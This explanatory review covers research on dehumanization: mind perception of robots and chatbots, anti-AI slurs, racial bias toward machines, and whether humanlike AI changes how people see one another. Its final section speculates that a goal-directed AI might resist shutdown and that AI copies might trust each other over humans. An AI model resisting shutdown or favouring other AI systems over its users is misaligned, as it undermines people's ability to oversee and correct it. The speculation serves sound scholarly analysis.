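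These results show that people don't take "true human" to mean "ideal human". They also count against measuring dehumanization by distance from an ideal, since participants did not think the ideal man was more humanlike. But they only partly answer Bloom, who was worried about people we seriously condemn, because neither Michael nor William is evil. Participants may have preferred William because "to err is human", a saying about weakness rather than commitment to good values.

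Phillips's later studies address the objection more directly. He reports that judgments of true humanness differ from dislike as well, and that denying a group's true humanness predicts hostility towards it even when he controls for dislike and for judgments of how ideal its members are. If he is right, denying a group's true humanness is more than having a low opinion of it. But the finding is a correlation, and controlling for dislike does not necessarily control for the belief that a group is evil.

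Some evidence suggests that people also distinguish between kinds of wrongdoing. In *'It's not just immoral!'* (2025), participants rated various wrongdoers on the Ascent scale. The more an act harmed others or degraded the body, the less evolved the wrongdoer seemed (*r* = −0.53 and −0.68). Participants also considered acts more wrong the more they involved cheating, disloyalty or defying authority, but these had no significant link with the Ascent ratings. Condemning someone therefore doesn't necessarily mean rating him as less human. Still, wrongdoers whose acts degraded the body may have received low ratings simply because such acts seem crude.

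### Indifference and hostility

If Rai and his colleagues are right, denying a person's mind matters most when whoever harms that person has no grievance against them. A factory owner who thinks his workers hardly notice exhaustion can overwork them without hating them. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind reduces instrumental violence against animals* (2023) offers some experimental support. People who were led to see animals as able to feel seemed to become less willing to harm them for human benefit, though some estimates were also compatible with no overall effect.

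Rai and colleagues apply the same idea to Nazi propaganda. They suggest that comparing Jews to rats may have fueled the hatred of Nazi officials less than it weakened the sympathy of ordinary Germans, who then did nothing to help.

Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, looked for signs of mind denial in 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945. They counted words for feeling, such as "hurt", and words for thinking and planning. Before July 1941, which they take as the start of the Holocaust, words for feeling became less common in passages about Jews (*p* = 0.03) but more common in other passages from the same documents. Once the Holocaust had begun, words for thinking and planning became more common in passages about Jews, which the researchers tentatively interpret as a shift towards portraying Jews as cunning and malevolent.

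The decline in words for feeling fits the idea that propaganda weakened sympathy before the killing. But more than 80 percent of the months before July 1941 had too little text to analyse. A word count also doesn't show whose feelings a passage describes, so it would include a sentence about Germans suffering at the hands of Jews. The evidence for a later shift is weaker still, because words for thinking and planning jumped by almost the same amount in passages that had nothing to do with Jews.

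People can also harm others out of indifference without denying that they have minds. The political scientist Jonathan Leader Maynard argues that British and American policymakers in the Second World War despised the Germans but rarely denied their humanity, and bombed German cities anyway. They may have thought that victory was worth the deaths, or given little thought to the people in those cities.

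Hostile harm seems to require believing that the victim has a mind, since the perpetrator wants him to suffer, to know why, or to admit defeat. If so, telling a lynch mob that its victim feels pain would do little good, because the mob already knows this and wants him to feel it. Persuading the mob that he is innocent might help more.

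## Do people judge robots and chatbots by the same standards?

In the dual model, a person who seems to lack warmth and emotional depth seems like a machine. A low rating for feeling may therefore be evidence of dehumanization when the target is a person, but it may be accurate when the target is a machine. For example, someone who says that a colleague has no feelings is wrong and probably means to be unkind, but someone who says this of a chatbot may be right.

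Denying that a machine can feel is an error only if the machine can feel. The error would also be a bias only if people held the machine to an unfair standard, for example by dismissing evidence of pain that ought to convince them. Nobody has shown that any current system can feel. According to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), claims that today's chatbots are conscious go beyond the available evidence and the consensus of experts.

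Some programs can plan, at least in the practical sense that they can break an instruction into steps and carry them out. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call such a system an "agentic tool", meaning that it can pursue goals without humanlike intentions or moral responsibility. Someone who denies that these programs can plan at all is already mistaken, even if he is right that they feel nothing.

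The opposite error is to credit a machine with feelings it doesn't have. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that people who see a mind in an AI system may be easier to manipulate, and may blame the system for harm that its makers or users caused. If machines could feel, however, ignoring their interests might be a serious wrong, and *The second half of harness design* (2026) warns that either error could do harm. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has proposed that moral concern can also begin with our relationships to things, not only with what they are like inside. On that view, learning that a robot feels nothing would not fully settle how to treat it.

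### Why people see minds in machines

Anthropomorphism means attributing human mental states or traits to something that is not human. In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three factors determine how much people do it.

1. People know more about human minds than about any other kind, so they draw on that knowledge when something looks or behaves like a person. The theory calls this elicited agent knowledge.
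2. They want to understand and predict what happens around them, and assuming that a thing has intentions is often a convenient way to do so. This is effectance motivation.
3. They want company, and those who lack it are more inclined to find it in pets, gadgets or gods. This is sociality motivation.

A chatbot could engage all three, since it uses human language, often does things its user didn't expect, and is available at any hour to someone who is lonely. The theory also suggests that people might overlook the mind of a stranger who seems very different from them, whose behaviour they don't need to predict and whose company they don't want, because they have little reason to think about what he feels.

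The theory explains when people anthropomorphize, but not whether they are right to. Freire and colleagues think language makes it especially easy to anthropomorphize mistakenly. Until recently, only people could hold a long and varied conversation, so it was reasonable to treat such a conversation as a sign of a mind. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for sensing a mind behind fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. The impression may persist even when users know they are talking to a computer.

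### Ratings of ChatGPT, robots and a rock

In the 2007 mind survey, the robot Kismet scored in the middle on agency and very low on experience. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans about 14 real AI systems and 12 other entities, from a plate to an adult human. Each participant rated about half of them from 0 to 100 on experience (feeling pain and pleasure) and agency (planning and self-control). Participants also rated moral agency (how wrong it would be for the entity to harm someone, and how responsible it would be) and moral patiency (how wrong it would be to harm the entity, and how much moral concern it deserves).

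| Rating | Lowest of all | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 4.0 (rock) | 21.9 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 39.4 (Cicero, which plays the game Diplomacy) | 93.7 |
| Experience | 3.6 (plate) | 4.9 (Roomba, a vacuum cleaner) | 16.9 (Jennie) | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | 9.3 (plate) | 23.2 (Roomba) | 54.6 (self-driving Tesla) | 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | 11.7 (rock) | 18.4 (Roomba) | 35.9 (Jennie) | 95.4 |

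Participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Even Jennie, a robot that looks and moves like a puppy, scored far below an ant on experience. The agency ratings are harder to defend as accurate. AlphaZero plays chess better than the best human players, yet participants gave it about the same agency rating as a chicken. They may have thought it has no self-control because it follows a program, or underestimated how much planning chess requires.

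Other surveys seem to find much more belief in machine minds. *The second half of harness design* cites one in which 67 percent of 300 US residents thought it at least possible that ChatGPT has subjective experience. Frequent users were more likely to think so. The two results are compatible, because someone who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that ChatGPT feels something can agree that it is possible and still rate its capacity for pain close to zero.

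Direct questions about belief give a lower figure. For *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) surveyed 1,099 Americans in late 2024, chosen to represent the population. Seventeen percent believed that sentient robots or AIs already exist, 45 percent did not, and 38 percent were unsure. Among 1,510 people from Prolific, an online platform that supplies many research volunteers, 11 percent believed it. The Prolific sample also credited AI with less mind and showed less moral concern for it. Ladak and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, so their participants' ratings are probably somewhat lower than the general public's would be.

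In the same survey series, people's perception of mind in AI and their moral concern for it both rose significantly between 2021 and 2023, according to Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026). Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) combined one round from 2021 with two from 2023, for a total of 3,500 people.

### What makes a chatbot seem human

People's beliefs about these systems also depend on how others describe them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 Americans without expertise in AI to watch either no video or a video less than five minutes long. The videos presented language models as machines that predict text, as tools, or as companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

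| Capacities | After the companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (remembering, reasoning) | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional (having intentions, being self-aware) | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological (such as feeling tired) | 1.14 | 1.12 |

All the groups credited language models with a good deal of thought, little emotion and almost no bodily feeling. This is close to what we would expect for a machine under Weisman and colleagues' scheme of body, heart and mind. The companion video raised ratings of thought and emotion by about half a point. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, and it appeared again in August 2025 among 604 new participants who rated ten of the capacities.

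Half a point is a modest change, and participants may not have thought the models felt more. The "emotional" group also includes free will, beliefs and intentions, so people may have become readier to describe a model as wanting things without supposing that it can suffer. People who watched the video presenting models as machines saw no less mind in them than people who watched nothing, perhaps because most people already thought of models as machines.

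*Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) presents nine studies showing that people judge AI systems by warmth and competence, the two qualities by which the stereotype content model sorts human groups. Systems seemed warmer when their interests matched human interests, and more competent when they worked without human oversight.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues then varied these qualities in live conversations (*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, 2026). Each of 115 participants had 18 exchanges with a chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. The researchers instructed the chatbot to show a minimal, medium or maximal amount of two qualities at a time. These were warmth and competence for 58 participants, and cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective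 empathy (sharing the feeling) for the other 57. The table shows how much ratings on a seven-point scale rose between the minimal and maximal versions.

| Quality | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence | not significant | 2.31 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | not significant |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Competence made the chatbot seem much more trustworthy but not noticeably more human, while warmth contributed most to making it seem human. This fits the dual model, in which warmth is one of the human nature traits that distinguish people from machines. We already expect a computer to be competent, so its competence is little evidence that it is like us.

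Participants were 21 years old on average and came from one university and the surrounding area. They rated how human the chatbot seemed, which is different from believing that it has feelings. Participants could notice that a friendly message sounded more like something a person would write and still be certain that a program had written it.

### Does attributed feeling bring moral concern?

In the 2007 survey, people thought it more painful to harm the characters they credited with more experience. Ladak and colleagues similarly found that the more experience participants attributed to an AI system, the more moral concern they thought it deserved. For AI systems, attributed experience predicted moral concern more than twice as strongly as attributed agency did. It also predicted moral concern more strongly for AI systems than for the other entities. In this respect, people seem to judge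 machines by the same standard they apply to animals and to one another.

But not all of this concern depends on feeling. Participants gave the self-driving car higher moral patiency ratings than ChatGPT, although they did not credit it with significantly more experience. Smashing a car is wrong because it belongs to somebody and may have somebody inside it, so asking how wrong it is to "harm" the car can't separate these reasons from concern for the car itself. The car's high moral agency score has a similar problem. Half of it comes from a question about how wrong it would be for the car to harm a person, and running someone over is terrible whether or not the car is to blame.

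Experiments give better evidence that believing an AI can feel affects how people judge it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,702 people learned about an AI that was autonomous (self-governing), sentient (able to sense and feel), both, or neither. Describing the AI as sentient increased moral consideration for AI more than describing it as autonomous did, but autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening. Because the experiments presented the AI's sentience as a fact, the results show what people would think if they were convinced a machine could feel, but not what would convince them.

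Moral concern may also lead people to perceive minds. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which people attributed minds and the capacity for pain to digital avatars that someone had harmed. If seeing a victim leads people to perceive a mind, part of the correlation between perceived experience and moral concern exists because the concern came first.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, studied reactions to real robots. They showed each of 201 people one of three videos, about 35 seconds long, in which humans broke the legs of a six-legged "spider" robot, kicked over a two-legged robot, or hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid one. These were the average ratings:

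| Robot | How human it seemed | Anger | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-legged | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Two-legged | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 |
| Humanoid | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 |

Both of the more humanlike robots made people angrier than the spider did. The two-legged robot also made them feel guiltier, but the difference in guilt between the humanoid and the spider was only marginally significant. The abuse differed between videos, though, and taunting a robot may be more annoying to watch than dismantling one, whatever the robot looks like. The researchers also didn't measure how much participants thought each robot could feel.

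In written comments, some participants reasoned that the spider robot "can't feel any pain, so it's no big deal". Others felt sorry for it and thought themselves irrational for doing so. Those who felt sorry resemble Smith's dehumanizers, who can't help responding to their victims as human beings, except that they were probably right that the robot felt nothing. People can therefore sympathize with a machine while firmly believing that it feels nothing, so their sympathy is poor evidence that they think it has a mind.

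Sympathy of this kind can still affect what people do. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, 2025) reports an online experiment with 244 people, who helped a chatbot more when it had a human identity or expressed emotions. Empathy statistically accounted for these effects. This resembles the reported link between a victim's emotions and willingness to help after Hurricane Katrina, but helping a chatbot takes little effort and may also benefit the helper by improving the chatbot.

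### Machines as an outgroup

Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people perceive AI systems as an outgroup. Ladak and colleagues describe another study, in which people placed various entities closer to or further from the centre of their moral concern. Participants placed "artificial intelligence" and "robots" further out than apple trees and murderers.

A result like this can be explained without any special hostility toward machines, because most people doubt that a robot is sentient or alive, while a murderer can feel pain and an apple tree is alive. The same result between human groups would be alarming, since members of both groups can suffer equally. To show that group membership itself matters, researchers would have to hold the machine's abilities constant and change only whether it seems to be "one of us".

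Still, people's attitudes to machines go beyond the indifference that Haslam expects towards those who seem mechanical. In the representative sample from 2024, 66 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Some may want to spare machines from suffering and others to protect themselves, but we can't infer their motives from the figure alone.

Some people now use special insults to express open contempt for machines. "Clanker", a word from the Star Wars films and series, became popular in 2025 as an insult for AI and products that use it, including delivery robots and automated customer service, according to Prospect's *Is it okay to say clanker?* (2025). Prospect also lists "tinskin", "copperblood" and "wireback". "Wireback" closely resembles an ethnic slur for Mexican immigrants.

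Mütt (2026), in *Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives*, examined arguments about words like "clanker" in news articles and on Reddit. Scholars usually define a slur as a word that expresses contempt for people because they belong to a particular social group. "Clanker" doesn't fit this definition because its usual target is not a group of people. Many Reddit users made a similar point. Others still treated the word as slur-like, some because they thought the people using it also used other slurs.

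Calling a person a robot denies the mind and feelings he has, whereas calling a robot a clanker may only be a crude way of insisting that it is a machine. Mütt suggests that people can use the word to counter humanlike descriptions of AI. This defence is weaker for insults modelled on racist ones, because they are also jokes about a human group and can offend that group whether or not any machine has feelings.

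### Racial bias towards machines

Researchers can test for bias in how people judge machines without deciding whether machines have minds. If people judge two otherwise identical machines differently because one seems Black and the other White, the difference can't come from an accurate view of what machines are like.

In a study summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, people watched and commented on videos of female androids that looked Black, White and East Asian. The Black and Asian androids each attracted more than twice as many dehumanizing comments as the White one. None of the three is human, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Comments about the Black android were more negative overall than those about either of the others, so general dislike is a less obvious explanation for the dehumanizing comments about the Asian one. However, the difference can be attributed to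 race only if the androids and videos were alike in other ways, such as how realistic the faces were.

People can associate machines with a race even when the machines have no faces, too. In *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence*, Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2026) asked 459 Americans which race they associated with six technologies, including AI, chatbots and self-driving cars. The sample had equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic or Latino participants. Dolan (2026), in *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds*, reports that participants chose "White" for 72 percent of the technologies on average. Another 465 people wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. They named a race for 75 percent of the technologies, and 71 percent of those answers were "White". Participants of every racial background showed the pattern,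 and further studies found a similar association in Japan and India.

The 75 percent figure suggests that people who assign a race to AI tend to choose White. It doesn't show that people usually think of chatbots as having a race, because the question asked for one and a cooperative participant would try to supply it. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz offer two explanations for the choice: Western stereotypes connect Whiteness with intelligence and technical skill, and people may also be thinking of those who build AI, use it and supply its data.

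The association was linked to greater trust in AI recommendations. In the result closest to discrimination, participants gave less intellectually demanding work to systems described as trained on data from Black and Latino adults than to identical systems described as trained on data from White adults or unspecified people. This suggests that they thought the first group of systems was less intelligent, though it doesn't show that they saw the systems themselves as Black or Latino. They may have assumed that Black and Latino adults know less and that a system trained on their data would too. In that case, participants were prejudiced against people and applied that prejudice when assigning work to the systems.

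Researchers disagree about whether racial bias towards robots persists outside the laboratory, according to Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?*. People who work beside the same robot every day learn what it can do, and its colour may then matter less to them than it did on a questionnaire.

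## Does dealing with humanlike machines change how people see one another?

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, argue that crediting a machine with feelings can change how people see both the machine and other humans. They expect a machine that seems emotionally capable to narrow the perceived gap between machines and people, partly by making people seem less human. However, people may also think more of the machine without thinking any less of human beings.

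### How a machine could make people seem less human

The hypothesis builds on older research about how a single example affects our view of a whole category. People trust politicians in general less after thinking about one involved in a scandal, an effect psychologists call assimilation. An example that seems too extreme to be typical can have the opposite effect, called contrast. For instance, people who compare themselves with the basketball player Michael Jordan rate themselves as less athletic.

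Kim and McGill apply this to machines in three steps.

1. A machine that seems to understand and express emotions seems to have more of a mind.
2. This makes it similar enough to people to affect how we think of human beings in general.
3. We still credit the machine with much less mind than a person, so our view of human beings shifts downwards.

This effect has been called assimilation-induced dehumanization. It requires neither hostility nor an outgroup, unlike most of the dehumanization that psychologists study.

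Kim and McGill tested the idea in five preregistered online experiments. In the first, participants watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour. They then said how much they supported replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and making warehouse staff wear wristbands that track every movement. Those who saw the robot dance attributed more mind to it (*d* = 0.51) and supported these plans more.

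The second experiment used the same videos, but half the participants also read that the robot had infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray vision. Everyone then rated people in general on eight statements, such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot". The other three experiments used written descriptions of AI that was either good at responding to emotions or not.

| Participants | Outcome | After the more emotional machine | After the less emotional machine | *d* |
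|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | Support for harsh working conditions (1 to 7) | 3.04 | 2.64 | 0.38 |
| 451, robot with ordinary abilities | Dehumanization of people (1 to 7) | 3.32 | 2.99 | 0.32 |
| 451, robot with superhuman vision | Dehumanization of people (1 to 7) | 2.83 | 3.16 | −0.37 |
| 651 | Dehumanization of people (1 to 7) | 3.12 | 2.86 | 0.21 |
| 280 | Humanness of a random stranger (0 to 100) | 77.8 | 83.4 | 0.27 |
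| 280 | Chose an Amazon gift card | 65% | 52% | |
| 331 | Humanness of a human operator (0 to 100) | 83.7 | 88.3 | 0.23 |
| 331 | Donated a bonus to help staff | 37% | 50% | |

The 451 participants in the second experiment appear in two rows because the effect reversed when the robot had superhuman vision. Kim and McGill explain this as contrast, since a robot with X-ray vision is clearly unlike people. If participants had thought less of people because the robot was more capable, the more powerful robot should have made people look worse, so the reversal also makes that explanation less likely.

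The experiment with 651 people suggests that intelligence alone doesn't have this effect. Each participant read about a therapy program that responds to subtle emotions, a program that makes complex medical diagnoses, or a program that summarizes survey answers. Participants saw the diagnosis program as better at thinking and planning than the survey program but no more able to feel, and reading about it did not significantly change how they rated people.

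### Does dehumanization explain the mistreatment?

The effects are small, and several results from the last two experiments only narrowly reach statistical significance (*p* = 0.024 and 0.036 for the humanness ratings, and 0.036 for the gift cards). Other researchers could easily fail to reproduce results like these.

The desirability confound is a problem here too. Most of the eight statements about people are insults, so participants may have agreed with them because they had a lower opinion of people. Kim and McGill's first experiment did measure general attitudes to humans, which hardly differed between the two groups (5.12 and 5.01 on a seven-point scale), but it didn't measure how human people seemed. None of the five experiments measured both.

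The results on mistreatment also have other possible explanations. Participants read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses before choosing between an Amazon and a Costco gift card, and Kim and McGill counted choosing Amazon as a sign of indifference to its workers. The group that chose Amazon more often had just read an article praising AI, which may have made them think better of technology companies. In the last experiment, participants could donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service staff. Those who had read about an assistant that meets customers' emotional needs may have thought the staff had an easier job.

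Kim and McGill's analysis is consistent with such explanations. They propose that a more humanlike machine makes people seem less humanlike, which leads to worse treatment of them. The coefficient for this indirect effect was 0.04 in the gift card experiment, compared with 0.51 for the total effect, and 0.03 compared with 0.54 in the donation experiment. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the effect on behaviour came about in some other way.

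*Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports four studies in which people who were more inclined to anthropomorphize also dehumanized other people more. This fits the hypothesis that dealing with humanlike machines changes how people see one another, but loneliness might also explain it, if lonely people look for company in their devices and feel distant from other people.

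### How AI affects the people who use it

Dang and Liu (2026), in *Dehumanization risks associated with artificial intelligence use*, review research on the related question of whether using AI leads people to deny the user's humanity. They distinguish three levels: how users feel the AI treats them, how they see themselves, and how others see them.

Patients who received a diagnosis from an AI health app were more likely to feel reduced to a number than those diagnosed by a professional. This feeling is a form of meta-dehumanization. It went away when researchers described the diagnosis as personalized, so the patients may have objected to standardized treatment more than to the AI.

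Dang and Liu acknowledge that there is no direct evidence yet that AI leads users to see themselves as less human. They cite lower self-worth among employees who depend on AI and more loneliness among those who use it often at work. But people can feel useless or lonely without doubting their humanity. Kim and McGill also leave this question open, though they suggest that people who work alongside very humanlike machines might become more willing to accept dehumanizing conditions.

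There is more evidence about how others see AI users. Dang and Liu (2024), in *Extended artificial intelligence aversion*, report eight preregistered studies in which 2,317 participants judged people who sought advice from AI, in one scenario about a wedding present for a friend. Participants saw these people as less human, and especially as less capable of emotion. According to the 2026 review, people also see AI users as less friendly, rational and mature, and offer them less support.

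Participants may simply have thought that someone who asks a program what to give a friend doesn't care much about the friend. That judgment of one person's conduct may be unfair, but it differs from assimilation, in which meeting a humanlike machine lowers our view of people in general, whether or not they use AI.

### Thinking of people as language models

Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, argues that language models may change how people understand human thought. "LLMorphism", from "large language model", is Capraro's term for the biased belief that human thinking works like a language model. People may come to suspect this because language models can now produce fluent, humanlike language.

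Capraro suggests two ways the belief could spread. People may notice that humans and language models produce similar sentences and infer that similar processes lie behind them. They may also adopt the vocabulary of language models, calling a false memory a "hallucination" or an upbringing "training data". Earlier generations similarly borrowed descriptions of the mind from hydraulics and computers.

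The inference is invalid because different processes can produce the same output. A pocket calculator and a child can both answer "56" to seven times eight. Capraro accepts some comparisons, since people do predict words and recombine what they have learned, but considers it a mistake to turn these partial similarities into a general account of human thought that leaves out the body, emotions and responsibility to others.

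Nobody has tested the claim directly. Capraro says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has, and proposes a questionnaire to measure it. Researchers could then vary people's exposure to language models and test whether more exposure makes them more likely to describe human thought in these terms. Capraro predicts that people who hold the belief more strongly will consider workers easier to replace and hold people less responsible for what they do. It isn't clear who would be most susceptible. Frequent users might find the comparison more natural, but people who understand the technology might be more aware of the differences.

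Kim and McGill found that a highly intelligent diagnosis program did not make people seem less human. This does not clearly contradict Capraro, because participants rated whether people are cold or unsophisticated, not how people think.

Even if many people came to hold this belief, it would not necessarily be dehumanization. Capraro distinguishes the belief from dehumanization because someone can hold it without contempt and apply it to themselves too. They might also believe that people choose their words much as a language model does and still be certain that people feel pain. The belief would matter most for moral concern if it led people to doubt each other's feelings, and a questionnaire only about thinking would not detect that doubt.

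### Calling an opponent a bot

On social media, people sometimes dismiss an opponent as a "bot", an account run by a program. In *You are a Bot!* (2023), Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner studied about a decade of such accusations in English on Twitter. Accused accounts scored significantly higher in the early years than in later years on Botometer, a tool that estimates how likely an account is to be automated. The researchers conclude that people first used "bot" to claim that an account was automated, and later used it as a political insult, which the researchers regard as a form of dehumanization.

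The falling scores are reasonable evidence that accusers became less accurate, but they don't show what accusers believed. Bots may have become harder for both people and Botometer to detect. Sincerely mistaking a person's account for an automated one is different from denying that person's humanity. In Vaes and colleagues' two-phase model, the accuser hasn't detected a mind that he could then deny.

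People who know that their opponent is human but call him a bot anyway come closer to mechanistic dehumanization. They usually seem to mean that he repeats slogans and doesn't think for himself, which fits the dual model's description of a person seen as rigid and interchangeable. But they aren't necessarily denying that he can suffer, and many probably hope that the insult will annoy him. To find out whether the insult goes with reduced moral concern, researchers would have to ask accusers how much they think their opponents feel, or observe how they treat them afterwards.

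The history of the English word "bot" may not apply to other languages. In *Multilingual Bot Accusations*, Fröhling, Li and Assenmacher (2024) compared several languages and found three patterns of accusation.

### Robots and prejudice between human groups

Machines might also bring people closer together. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) argue that differences of race or religion seem smaller when people think about robots, because all humans then look like members of one group. They call this sense of closeness to all people "panhumanism". Across six studies with 3,312 participants, thinking about robots was associated with less prejudice (average effect *d* = 0.26).

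In one study, 599 people rated how they would feel about immigrants and people of a different race, religion or sexual orientation in roles such as their doctor or their child's spouse. The half who also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for these roles rated the human groups almost 8 points higher on a 100-point scale. This may be because people seem more acceptable when compared with a robot, rather than because participants became less prejudiced. Ratings of Arabs on the Ascent scale similarly depended on which other groups were listed. Participants didn't rate their own group, so we can't tell whether the gap between it and the other groups narrowed.

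Another study avoids the second problem. Participants imagined they were the treasurer of a future community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among its members, an average of about $100 each. When the community was entirely human, White participants gave Black and Asian members $4.37 less on average than they gave White members. When it also included robots, the difference was $1.50 and no longer statistically significant. This reduction was itself significant (*p* = 0.04), but the money was imaginary and the gap was small even without robots.

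The evidence that panhumanism explains the effect is mixed. In a study of 583 people, those who wrote about the growing robot workforce placed more human groups in the same category as themselves than those who wrote about breakfast or an anxious moment, but they were no less prejudiced overall. A final study of 607 people found both more panhumanism and more favourable ratings of other groups. However, participants received instructions to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which may have suggested the answer.

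### How both results could hold

Kim and McGill measured how human people seem in general, whereas Jackson and colleagues measured how differently people treat human groups. Both can change at once. For example, someone might rate their own group 90 out of 100 for humanness and another group 80, then rate them 84 and 79 after dealing with an emotional chatbot. Both groups would seem less human to that person, but the gap between them would have halved. No study described here measured both outcomes.

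The kind of machine may also matter. Jackson and colleagues presented robots as a separate group, often one that was taking human jobs, which should encourage contrast. Kim and McGill mostly described machines that share our emotional abilities, which should encourage assimilation. In their research, a dancing robot with superhuman vision made people seem more human, which supports this explanation.

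But this explanation doesn't fit all the findings. Jackson and colleagues' final study described robots that seem very humanlike, since they might marry people and run for office, yet the description still reduced prejudice. They suggest that humanoid robots are more likely to unite people than are machines such as self-checkout counters, which people may see as mere economic competition. Kim and McGill suggest a possible reason: a robot that looks almost human may threaten people's sense of being special and lead them to insist on one another's humanity. If so, only moderately humanlike machines would lower our view of people. An experiment could test this by varying both how emotional a robot seems and how human it looks, then asking participants to rate their own group and another.

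Neither set of experiments shows what happens over years of living with such machines. Jackson and colleagues also compared 37 countries and found that prejudice had risen more in those that automated fastest over 42 years, partly because unemployment had risen. People who lose their jobs to machines may blame immigrants, especially if they don't know that machines replaced them.

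## Could an artificial mind come to see people as less than human?

A sufficiently capable AI might one day judge people's minds against its own, as people do when they rate a robot's mind. No such AI exists yet, so nobody can survey one. The arguments about it extend findings about people, or thought experiments, to minds that may work very differently.

"Less than human" is also a poor description of what such a mind might think, because it could know that people are human and attach no importance to that. A better question is whether it would rate people low by its own standard of a full mind. People use themselves as the standard when they judge other minds. Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal (2015) cite research showing that people attribute more mental states to an animal the more it resembles humans in body and behaviour. An AI that likewise used itself as the standard might rate people low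 for their poor memories and inconsistent preferences.

But an artificial mind might not use itself as the standard. Language models learn largely from human writing, where nearly every mind described in detail is human, so a model could well absorb the human standard and rank itself low.

### Would it have our reasons?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people dehumanize each other. Their explanations are about humans, so we can only infer whether an AI would share these reasons.

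Fear of death is one proposed reason people emphasize their own group's humanness. According to terror management theory, which Vaes and colleagues review, people know they will die and ease that fear by living up to the values of their culture. Bodies that sicken, smell and excrete remind them that they are mortal animals, so they emphasize whatever makes them and their group uniquely human. In a 2010 experiment, people who thought about their own death credited their own group with more humanness than did people who thought about something equally unpleasant but unrelated to death.

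This motive seems unlikely to carry over to AI. An AI has no animal body to disown, and Crable notes in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that AI has no fear of death. A system with a goal might still resist being shut down, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off, but it could resist without thinking any less of people.

People may also deny others' feelings to avoid the strain of empathy. A system that feels nothing has no such strain. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (*In praise of empathic AI*, 2024) reported from their own informal trials that an early ChatGPT expressed sympathy without tiring and offered it equally to different groups. They were describing its words and took no position on whether it could really empathize. Still, working out what someone feels takes computation even when it isn't painful. A system short of computing power could use less by treating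 people as examples of a type, as a busy clerk does. Vaes and colleagues accept that mind denial can come from inability as well as unwillingness, so this might count as mind denial too, although more computing power could fix an inability of this kind but not a motive.

Ideas about rank could also lead an AI to see people as less than human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that believing humans are superior to animals encourages people to dehumanize one another. Vaes and colleagues describe a related theory by Brandt and Reyna, in which people rank beings on a moral ladder, with demons and animals near the bottom and saints and gods near the top. An AI has no evolved desire for status, but it could learn this ranking from human writing. It's hard to guess where it would place itself, since our stories contain both godlike computers and contemptible ones.

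People also tend to dehumanize those who they think dehumanize them. An AI could easily find out that Americans rate ChatGPT's capacity for pain about as low as a rock's. Whether it would dehumanize people in return depends on whether the rating bothers it, and a system that feels nothing may have no reason to resent people for an accurate rating.

According to the self-domestication hypothesis, evolution favoured friendlier humans, who also became better at working out what others think and so could cooperate in larger groups. But the more widely people cooperate, the less likely others are to return the favour. The ability to understand minds may therefore have evolved to serve the group, leaving people free to dehumanize those who seem too different. Vaes and colleagues cite an experiment in which people given oxytocin, a hormone that promotes bonding and empathy, humanized their own group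 more than an outgroup.

Natural selection didn't shape AI, but returned favours matter to any agent that cooperates for gain. Copies of one system might find it easier to trust each other than to trust us, and if people had nothing left to offer, an AI that cooperated only for gain would stop cooperating with them. But companies train their assistants to cooperate with people above all, so if such an assistant has anything like an ingroup, that group may be its users.

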